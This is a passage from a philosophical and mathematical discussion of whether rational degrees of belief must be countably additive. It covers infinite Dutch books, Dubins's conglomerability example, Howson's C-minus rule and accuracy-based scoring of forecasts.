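Stern and Kadane compare five rules for deciding which combinations of ordinary bets an opponent may use. For each rule, they work out which quotients on an algebra of events protect the agent from a sure loss. The mathematician John Beam published one of the rules in 2007.

| Combinations the opponent may use | Quotients that prevent a sure loss |
|---|---|
| Finitely many bets (de Finetti) | Finitely additive probabilities |
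| In every outcome, the absolute gains and losses have a finite sum (Adams) | Countably additive probabilities |
| The same, with a single upper bound on that sum for all outcomes (Beam) | Countably additive probabilities |
| The absolute prices have a finite sum, and the agent's total converges in every outcome | Countably additive probabilities |
| The prices and the agent's total converge when added in the given order | Countably additive probabilities that divide the outcomes into finitely many indivisible events |

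An indivisible event here is one of positive probability that cannot be split into two events of positive probability.

Stern and Kadane proved that all countably additive quotients are safe under Adams's rule, a question Adams had left open. If the agent has quotient q on an event, a bet on it with stake s has an expected absolute gain or loss of 2q(1 − q)|s|. The actual gain or loss is at least half this amount in every outcome. So if the absolute gains and losses have a finite sum in even one outcome, their expected values also have a finite sum. For a countably additive agent, the expected total must then be 0 whether it is added by bet or by outcome, which rules out a sure loss.

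McGee's called-off bets lack this property. Each has a large expected absolute payoff but pays nothing in most outcomes, and at most two are in force in any outcome. If each called-off bet counted as a single bet under Adams's rule, McGee's book would satisfy the rule. The rule protects the countably additive agent only if we first break such bets down into ordinary ones.

The three rules in the middle of the table allow slightly different combinations. Suppose the agent pays 1 dollar for a 1-dollar bet on an event that is certain to happen, and repeats this purchase forever. Adams and Beam allow this combination because every purchase breaks even, but Stern and Kadane exclude it because the prices add up to infinity. Stern and Kadane also give a combination that their rule allows and Adams's does not. But exactly the same agents are safe from a Dutch book under all three rules, so a defender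 of countable additivity need not choose between them.

Under the last rule, even beliefs that hardly anyone considers irrational are open to a Dutch book. Suppose ticket i in a lottery has probability 1/2^i. These probabilities add up to 1, as countable additivity requires, but Stern and Kadane's method still gives a book against them. The opponent makes two lists of bets. On the first list, the agent buys a bet on each odd-numbered ticket and sells one on each even-numbered ticket, with a stake of 2^i/i dollars on ticket i. The price of the bet on ticket i is then 1/i dollars, so the agent pays a net 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, or about 0.69 dollars.

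On the second list, the agent reverses each of these bets at the same price but takes the tickets in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8, …, with two even numbers after each odd one. The agent receives 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is only about 0.35 dollars. If the opponent alternates between the lists, the running total of the prices still converges. Whichever ticket wins, the two payouts on it cancel, and the agent loses about 0.35 dollars.

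The agent has bought and sold the same bet on every ticket at the same price, so the loss comes entirely from the order of adding the prices. The method works whenever infinitely many exclusive events have positive probability, because the opponent can choose stakes that make the prices 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. It therefore also gives a Dutch book against the uniform distribution on an interval, as Beam had already found for a similar rule.

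### Freedman's bound on the running total

The statistician David Freedman proposed another rule in unpublished lecture notes of 2003. Let T_n be the agent's total on the first n bets. An infinite combination is admissible if T_n converges in every outcome and |T_n| stays below a single fixed bound for every n and every outcome. Lopez-Wild reports that under this rule there is a Dutch book against every agent whose quotients are not countably additive.

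The lottery book meets the condition, since the running total is always 0 or −1. McGee's book fails it, because after n bets the agent would gain 3 × 2^n − 3 dollars in one of the outcomes. The book that relied on reordering also fails, because it leaves the agent with ever larger stakes between a bet and its reversal.

No admissible book exists against a countably additive agent. The dominated convergence theorem implies that if the totals T_n stay within a fixed bound and converge in every outcome, their expected values converge to the expected value of the limit. Each T_n has an expected value of 0 at fair prices, so the limit does too, and a sure loss is impossible.

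Under Freedman's rule, the overpriced intervals also lead to a sure loss on their own, whereas under Williamson's condition they did so only once the agent priced the gaps as well. Stern and Kadane construct a book on the intervals alone whose running total stays bounded, so a defender of countable additivity can say that the original prices were already faulty. However, the agent in this book again buys and sells the same bets at the same prices in two different orders, so anyone who objects to reordering in the geometric lottery should hesitate to rely on it here.

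### Lopez-Wild's argument

Lopez-Wild uses Freedman's theorem to answer Pettigrew. A sure loss is a sign of irrationality only if the agent could have avoided it. McGee showed that even countably additive agents cannot avoid a sure loss when there is no limit on the books allowed. But they can avoid every sure loss from a suitably restricted class of books, while agents who violate countable additivity cannot. Lopez-Wild concludes that only agents of the second kind are irrational.

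Lopez-Wild restricts the class to books whose expected values converge, rather than to books with bounded running totals. The expected gain on the first n bets must approach the expected gain on the whole book as n grows. McGee's book fails this test because its expected gains approach 2, while the expected gain on the whole book is −1.

The lottery book also fails this condition. The agent assigns probability 0 to one of the first n tickets winning, so giving away bets on those tickets has an expected gain of 0 for every n. Giving away a bet on every ticket has an expected gain of −1, so the expected gains of the finite parts do not converge to that of the whole. Any book of fair bets with a guaranteed minimum loss also fails, because each finite part has an expected gain of 0 and the whole has a negative one.

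A book without a minimum loss can pass the test. Suppose the agent in the lottery gives away a bet of 1/i dollars on each ticket i. The agent loses 1/k dollars if ticket k wins, but the probability of losing more than any fixed positive amount is 0, so the expected loss is 0. Such books don't help the argument, because Lopez-Wild requires each bet to be strictly favourable. The first bet then has a positive expected gain, and each later bet adds to it. A book that loses in every outcome has an expected gain of at most 0, so the expected gains of its finite parts can't approach that of the whole book. Under this test no agent is open to a Dutch book of strictly favourable bets, whether or not the agent's quotients are countably additive.

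The mistake is to infer from boundedness that the expected values converge. The dominated convergence theorem guarantees this only for countably additive probabilities, and the argument is aimed at agents whose probabilities are not countably additive. If the expected values for the lottery book were calculated with a countably additive probability instead of the agent's own, they would converge, because the chance that one of the first n tickets wins would approach 1. But this would judge the agent by the axiom in dispute.

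Lopez-Wild can repair the argument by going back to Freedman's bound. Admissible books then exist against exactly those agents who violate countable additivity, so McGee's example no longer shows that every agent is equally exposed. Lopez-Wild defends a bound on the practical ground that real gamblers have a fixed amount of cash. The limit must apply to the running total, not just to the size of each bet. Arntzenius and colleagues show how to divide each of McGee's bets into smaller ones that risk 1 dollar each for a gain of more than 2, and the package as a whole still loses 1 dollar.

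Even if cash is limited, a rational person's utilities may have no upper bound. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a Methuselah for whom, given any chance above 0, there is some number of extra years large enough that he would give up a guaranteed dollar for that chance of living them. His utilities must be unbounded, and the preference seems perfectly consistent. The repaired argument can allow for this because it requires a bound only on the books that count as evidence of irrationality.

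### Whether a bound answers de Finetti

The bound does not justify extending the package assumption to infinitely many bets. An agent who believes the lottery is fair values a gift of bets on any finite number of tickets at 0 and a gift of bets on all of them at −1 dollar. These values are inconsistent only if the value of a bounded infinite package must be the limit of the values of its finite parts. Applied to one bet on each ticket, this assumption again requires the quotients to add up to 1.

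Saying that the loss is avoidable does not help either, because the agent could avoid it either by giving up the uniform belief or by keeping it and refusing to give away all the bets at once. Lopez-Wild's argument works only if the agent may not refuse. De Finetti's bookmaker comes close to this, since he must accept every bet at the posted prices, and a critic can ask what would happen if infinitely many customers each wanted a different ticket.

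Regazzini would reject the question, arguing that the conditions needed to define the gain from infinitely many bets are foreign to the ordinary meaning of probability. This is a fair complaint about a general definition of coherence, since the last rule in Stern and Kadane's comparison gives such a different result from the others. It is a weaker objection to the lottery book, which satisfies all four infinite rules and Freedman's. The agent would lose exactly 1 dollar by giving away a bet on every ticket. De Finetti can accept this and still deny that an agent willing to give away any single bet must be willing to give away all of them together.

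## What finite additivity costs when evidence arrives

An agent who refuses to combine infinitely many bets can still face a certain loss from just two bets if evidence arrives between them. The mathematician Lester Dubins devised the standard example. Hypotheses A and B each have probability 1/2. If A is true, someone draws a number in a de Finetti lottery. If B is true, the number is n with probability 1/2^n. The agent will see the number but not how it was drawn.

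Suppose the number is 3. It had probability 0 under A and 1/8 under B, so its overall probability was 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16. Bayes's theorem divides the probability of "A and 3" by the probability of 3:

P(A | 3) = (1/2 × 0) / (1/16) = 0.

For any other number n, the denominator is 1/2^(n+1), which is also positive, so the result is again 0. Even a very large number is evidence for B, because although it is very improbable under B, it is even less probable under A. The agent therefore knows before the draw that any number will make B certain, yet considers A and B equally likely.

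A probability is conglomerable in a partition if, whenever the probabilities of an event given each cell all lie in some interval, the event's overall probability lies in that interval too. Dubins's example violates this condition, because A has probability 0 given each number but 1/2 overall. This cannot happen in a finite partition, because the probability of an event is then the average of its probabilities given the cells, weighted by the probabilities of the cells. Countable additivity extends this averaging to infinite sequences of cells. In Dubins's example, however, the numbers have probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only 1/2. The remaining 1/2 is the probability of A, no part of which is assigned to any particular number.

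Dubins (1975) proved in *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations* that conglomerability is equivalent to a general version of this averaging rule. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1984, as they recall in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (2014), that every merely finitely additive probability fails to be conglomerable in some countable partition. Howson adds that this theorem needs some general conditions, including that the probability takes infinitely many values. The failure may be slight. If A had a prior probability of 0.01 in Dubins's example, learning any number would still reduce it to 0, but the agent's opinion would hardly change.

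### A sure loss from two bets

Before the draw, the agent buys a 1-dollar bet on A for 50 cents. After seeing the number, the agent conditionalises, which means setting its degree of belief in A to the probability it earlier gave A conditional on that number. The bet now seems worthless, so the agent sells it back for 1 cent. The agent has lost 49 cents, whatever the number and whether or not A is true. At an initial price of 49 cents, both trades would have looked strictly favourable to the agent, who would still have lost 48 cents. The opponent needs no information that the agent lacks.

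De Finetti's doubts about adding up infinitely many gains do not apply here, since there are only two. But his definition of coherence concerns the prices an agent has at one time, and here the agent's price changes between the trades. Buying at 50 cents and selling at 1 cent need not be a mistake, since someone who backs a horse and then sees it fall may do the same. Unlike that bettor, the agent in Dubins's example knows beforehand that the price will drop.

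Schervish and colleagues work out a version in which the agent makes every bet before the draw. The agent sells a 1-dollar bet on B for 50 cents. For every number n, the agent also pays 1 dollar for a 1-dollar called-off bet on B given n. If B is true, the agent loses 50 cents on the first bet and breaks even on the called-off bet for the number drawn. If A is true, the agent keeps the 50 cents but loses 1 dollar on the called-off bet, which is again a net loss of 50 cents.

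This book needs a called-off bet for every number. If the opponent offered these bets only for numbers up to a million, the agent would gain 50 cents when A was true and the number was larger. De Finetti allows only finitely many bets, so his limit excludes this book. In the two-bet version, the agent sells only one bet, after the number is known. The agent is willing to sell whatever the number turns out to be, which may amount to making infinitely many conditional commitments, but has to carry out only one of them.

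Under de Finetti's limit, the agent does not count as incoherent but still takes the loss unless they refuse one of the trades. If the agent refuses to buy the bet because they foresee the later sale, they no longer treat 50 cents as a fair price for it. If they buy the bet and then refuse to sell it, they are not acting on the updated probability.

### Keeping the lottery

De Finetti replied to Dubins's example that such surprises are inevitable when we pass from the finite to the infinite, and that we call them paradoxical "only until we become accustomed to them". He also proposed another way to bet after the draw. The agent chooses a number k in advance, bets on B if the number drawn is at most k, and bets on A if it is larger.

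If A is true, the number exceeds k with probability 1, so the agent wins. If B is true, the agent wins with probability 1 − 1/2^k. The overall probability of winning is 1 − 1/2^(k+1), which is more than 99.9 per cent when k is 10. An agent who conditionalises always bets on B and wins with probability 1/2. As with Eve's apple, raising k always improves the agent's chances, but removing the limit brings them back to 1/2.

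The agent will find this plan hard to follow. If k is 10 and the number is 11, the plan requires a bet on A, although A has probability 0 given 11. Howson (2024) accepts that the betting strategy is sound but considers de Finetti's reply disingenuous, because it does not resolve the conflict between the probabilities before and after the draw. De Finetti had explained the probability of an event given H as the one you assign if you think you will learn H and nothing else. It seems to follow that someone who is sure to learn a number that makes A's probability 0 should already assign 0 to A. De Finetti did warn that this explanation was only preliminary.

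In 2014 Howson concluded that an agent who gives up countable additivity must also give up conditionalisation as a general rule. His argument used the reflection principle, which says that an agent who knows what opinion a sound method will produce should hold that opinion now. If conditionalisation were sound in Dubins's example, the agent would have to give A probability 0 before the draw, despite the information that supported 1/2. Howson found that absurd and rejected conditionalisation for this case.

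A well-known argument by the philosopher David Lewis implies that giving up conditionalization also exposes the agent to a sure loss. Suppose the agent plans to have a degree of belief of 0.2 in A after seeing the number 7, and an opponent knows this. Before the draw, the agent gives away a 1-dollar bet on A that is called off unless 7 comes up. Giving it away is fair because A has probability 0 given 7. The agent also buys a 10-cent bet on 7 at the fair price of about 0.04 cents. If 7 comes up, the agent buys a 1-dollar bet on A for 20 cents. The two bets on A cancel out, and the agent gains just under 10 cents on the number, for a net loss of just over 10 cents. If any other number comes up, the agent loses 0.04 cents.

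This loss also depends on trades at different times. If such losses show that an agent is irrational, Howson's proposal does not solve the problem. If they do not, the loss from conditionalising was no reason to abandon it. Howson later called his own proposal "a strategy of despair", because conditionalisation is the Bayesian account of learning from experience.

### Seidenfeld and Schervish's conflict

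In *A Conflict Between Finite Additivity and Avoiding Dutch Book* (1983), Teddy Seidenfeld and Mark Schervish argue that three of de Finetti's commitments cannot all be true. The first is that standards of rational preference, such as avoiding Dutch books, determine which beliefs are coherent. The second is that beliefs can be coherent even if they are only finitely additive. The third is that a rational person's preferences need not include any prize whose value is the same whatever happens.

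Their example is a milder version of Dubins's, which Stinchcombe (1997) presents in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*. An event E has probability 1/2. If E does not occur, a number is drawn, and it is n with probability 1/2^n. If E occurs, a fair coin toss determines whether the number comes from that same draw or from a de Finetti lottery. Each number is therefore half as probable if E occurs as if it does not, so E has probability 1/3 given any number.

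The agent can have 35 units of utility for certain, or a gamble that yields 60 if E does not occur and nothing if it does. Before the draw, the gamble is worth 30, so the agent prefers the certain 35. After the draw, the gamble is worth 40 whichever number is drawn, so the agent prefers the gamble. An agent who starts with the gamble will give up a little utility to exchange it for the 35 before the draw, and a little more to get the gamble back afterwards.

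Suppose we treat each number as a possible state of the world, and the gamble in that state as a prize. The gamble is then better than the 35 in every state, yet the agent prefers the 35. This violates dominance, the principle that one should not choose an option that is worse in every state. Dutch book arguments rely on this principle. De Finetti's follower can answer that dominance applies only to final prizes, and that the gamble is not one because its payoff still depends on E. But this answer requires prizes with a fixed value in all circumstances, which de Finetti did not want to assume. His refusal to assume them was probably the easiest of his commitments to give up, since he already used small sums of money to measure beliefs, but the agent would still pay twice.

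Stinchcombe removes the loss by adding states, and proves that under fairly general conditions one can embed the original states in a larger set and extend the agent's probability to a countably additive one. In this example the probabilities of the numbers add up to only 3/4. The new states have the remaining 1/4, and E occurs in all of them. The gamble is worth 40 given any number and 0 in the new states, so its overall value is 3/4 × 40 + 1/4 × 0 = 30. The agent's preferences before the draw don't change, but seeing a number is now evidence against E, because the draw could have ended in one of the new states instead.

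The larger set has some odd mathematical properties, and the agent can no longer assign a probability to every set of states. De Finetti had already objected to a similar proposal, calling the added states "fictitious". Stinchcombe replies that they are better thought of as initially unobserved. That reply is hard to reconcile with the original story, in which one of the ordinary numbers is certain to appear. If one always does, the agent who makes both exchanges still pays twice. The repair therefore replaces the agent's beliefs about the draw with similar ones, without showing that the original beliefs were harmless.

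### Certainty and infinite conjunctions

Howson's 2024 argument, by contrast, rules out the lottery. It starts from the idea that if the premises of a valid deduction are certain, so is its conclusion. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", anything that follows from infinitely many premises follows from finitely many of them. If each premise has probability 1, then by finite additivity so does any finite conjunction of them, and therefore so does the conclusion.

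Probability theory also uses infinitely long statements, such as "ticket 1 wins or ticket 2 wins or …", and the guarantee fails for them. In the de Finetti lottery, each of the statements "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on has probability 1. Together they imply that no ticket wins, which has probability 0. Howson therefore proposes the C-minus rule, under which the conjunction of countably many statements has probability 1 if each statement does.

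The C-minus rule excludes both the lottery and Dubins's probabilities. For each number n, the statement "if the number is n, A is false" has probability 1. By the rule, all these statements together have probability 1. Since some number must come up, they imply that A is false, so A cannot have probability 1/2.

De Finetti could object that probability 1 is weaker than certainty. The agent in the lottery gives "ticket 3 loses" probability 1 without ruling out that ticket 3 wins. In a lottery with a million tickets, the agent is almost certain that any given ticket will lose, but not that they all will. Howson has to explain why an infinite conjunction of claims with probability 1 should itself have probability 1, when even a long finite conjunction of highly probable claims need not be highly probable. De Finetti had told Fréchet that this was the point that needed proof.

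The C-minus rule is also too weak to exclude Seidenfeld and Schervish's example. Suppose the agent has opinions only about E and the number. Every combination then has positive probability. For example, "E occurs and the number is 1" has probability 1/8, and "E does not occur and the number is 1" has probability 1/4. Only a statement true in every combination has probability 1, so the rule holds trivially. Yet the probability of E is certain to fall from 1/2 to 1/3, and the agent still pays twice. The rule would exclude these beliefs only if the agent also had an opinion about whether the lottery was used, since "the lottery was used and the number is n" has probability 0 for every n.

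Countable additivity would rule out the example in either case. Howson leaves open whether to adopt it, but he does not think a failure of conglomerability is sufficient reason to do so just because it seems counterintuitive.

### Scoring forecasts for accuracy

De Finetti also had a test of coherence that uses forecasts instead of bets. For each event, the agent announces a probability p and receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event occurs and p² if it does not. The forecasts fail the test if some rival set of forecasts would lower the total penalty by at least a fixed positive amount in every outcome. De Finetti proved that, for finitely many forecasts, the same probabilities pass this test and the betting test.

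Schervish and colleagues found that the two tests come apart for infinitely many forecasts. In the de Finetti lottery, an agent who forecasts 0 for every ticket has a total penalty of 1, whichever ticket wins. Let a rival forecast q_i for ticket i, with at least one forecast different from 0, and let D be the sum of the squares of these forecasts. If ticket k wins, the rival's penalty is

1 − 2q_k + D.

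The rival's penalty is below 1 only if q_k is greater than D/2. If D is infinite, so is the penalty. If D is finite, the forecasts tend to 0, so only finitely many of them can exceed D/2. No rival therefore does better than the agent in every outcome. For example, a rival who forecasts 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on does better if ticket 1 or 2 wins, but worse if any other ticket does.

Schervish and colleagues prove a similar result for other merely finitely additive forecasts, if the expected total penalty is finite and the scoring rules meet a technical condition. An agent who makes a losing set of bets would have done better not to bet, but a forecaster has to give a forecast. The sure loss in the lottery therefore need not mean that the agent could have forecast more accurately.

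In Dubins's example, the agent forecasts 0.5 for B, but 1 for B given each number. The scorer counts the unconditional forecast and the conditional forecast for the number that comes up. A rival who forecasts 0.75 for B, both unconditionally and given each number, has a lower total penalty whether or not B is true.

| Forecasts | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for B, and 1 for B given each number | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
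| 0.75 for B, and 0.75 for B given each number | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 | 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 |

The rival's expected penalty is lower even by the agent's own probabilities, at 0.625 compared with the agent's 0.75. Schervish and colleagues prove that such a rival exists whenever conglomerability fails in a countable partition, if the scoring rules for different cells are similar enough. If the penalty for the forecast given n shrinks quickly as n grows, no rival is better by a fixed amount in every outcome.

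The lottery forecasts themselves therefore pass the accuracy test, but forecasts that violate conglomerability fail it. Every merely finitely additive probability violates conglomerability somewhere, so a defender of countable additivity can use the test against all of them. De Finetti could reply that the test requires infinitely many conditional forecasts in advance, just as the called-off book requires infinitely many bets. But he could not object that the total has no clear meaning, because only two forecasts count towards it in any outcome.

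### Partitions too large to list

Countably additive probabilities are conglomerable in every countable partition, but not always in uncountable ones. Arntzenius and colleagues show this with the example of Gretel, who throws a dart at a square board. Her beliefs about where it will land are roughly smooth. In particular, for any single point and any vertical line, if she learned that the dart had hit either the point or the line, she would be less than 99.9 per cent sure that it had hit the point.

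If we divide the board into more than 1,000 vertical strips, at least one must have a probability below 0.001. This strip contains as many vertical lines as there are points outside it, so we can pair each line in the strip with exactly one outside point. Each pair is a cell, and together the cells cover the board without overlapping. Given any cell, Gretel's probability that the dart is in the strip is more than 0.001, because she is less than 99.9 per cent sure that the dart hit the cell's outside point. But her overall probability for the strip is less than 0.001.

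Arntzenius and colleagues show how this leads to a loss, using a region with probability 1/3 overall and 2/3 given each cell. Gretel accepts a bet on which she pays 3 dollars if the dart lands in the region and receives 2 dollars otherwise. For each cell, she also accepts a called-off bet on which she receives 2 dollars if the dart is in the region and pays 3 dollars otherwise. Each bet has a positive expected gain, but together they lose her 1 dollar wherever the dart lands. An opponent could also wait until she learned the cell and then offer only that cell's bet, so she would lose 1 dollar on just two bets.

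Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that reasonable beliefs need not be conglomerable. A defender of countable additivity might instead reject the probabilities Gretel assigns given single cells, each of which has probability 0. In the standard countably additive theory, mathematicians define such probabilities relative to a whole family of events, so that they average out correctly. But given some cells, Gretel would then have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the dart had hit the single point and not the line.

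Requiring conglomerability in every partition would rule out almost all continuous distributions. Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle* that the reasons for countable additivity are also reasons for full additivity, under which any union of events with probability 0 has probability 0, however many events it contains.

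Howson offers a reason to stop at countable collections. A measurement locates a quantity only within some interval, and no interval can be divided into more than countably many intervals of positive length. To tell Gretel which cell the dart had hit, someone would need to know the dart's position to infinitely many decimal places, but every ticket number has finitely many digits. De Finetti could answer that no actual machine can display every whole number either.
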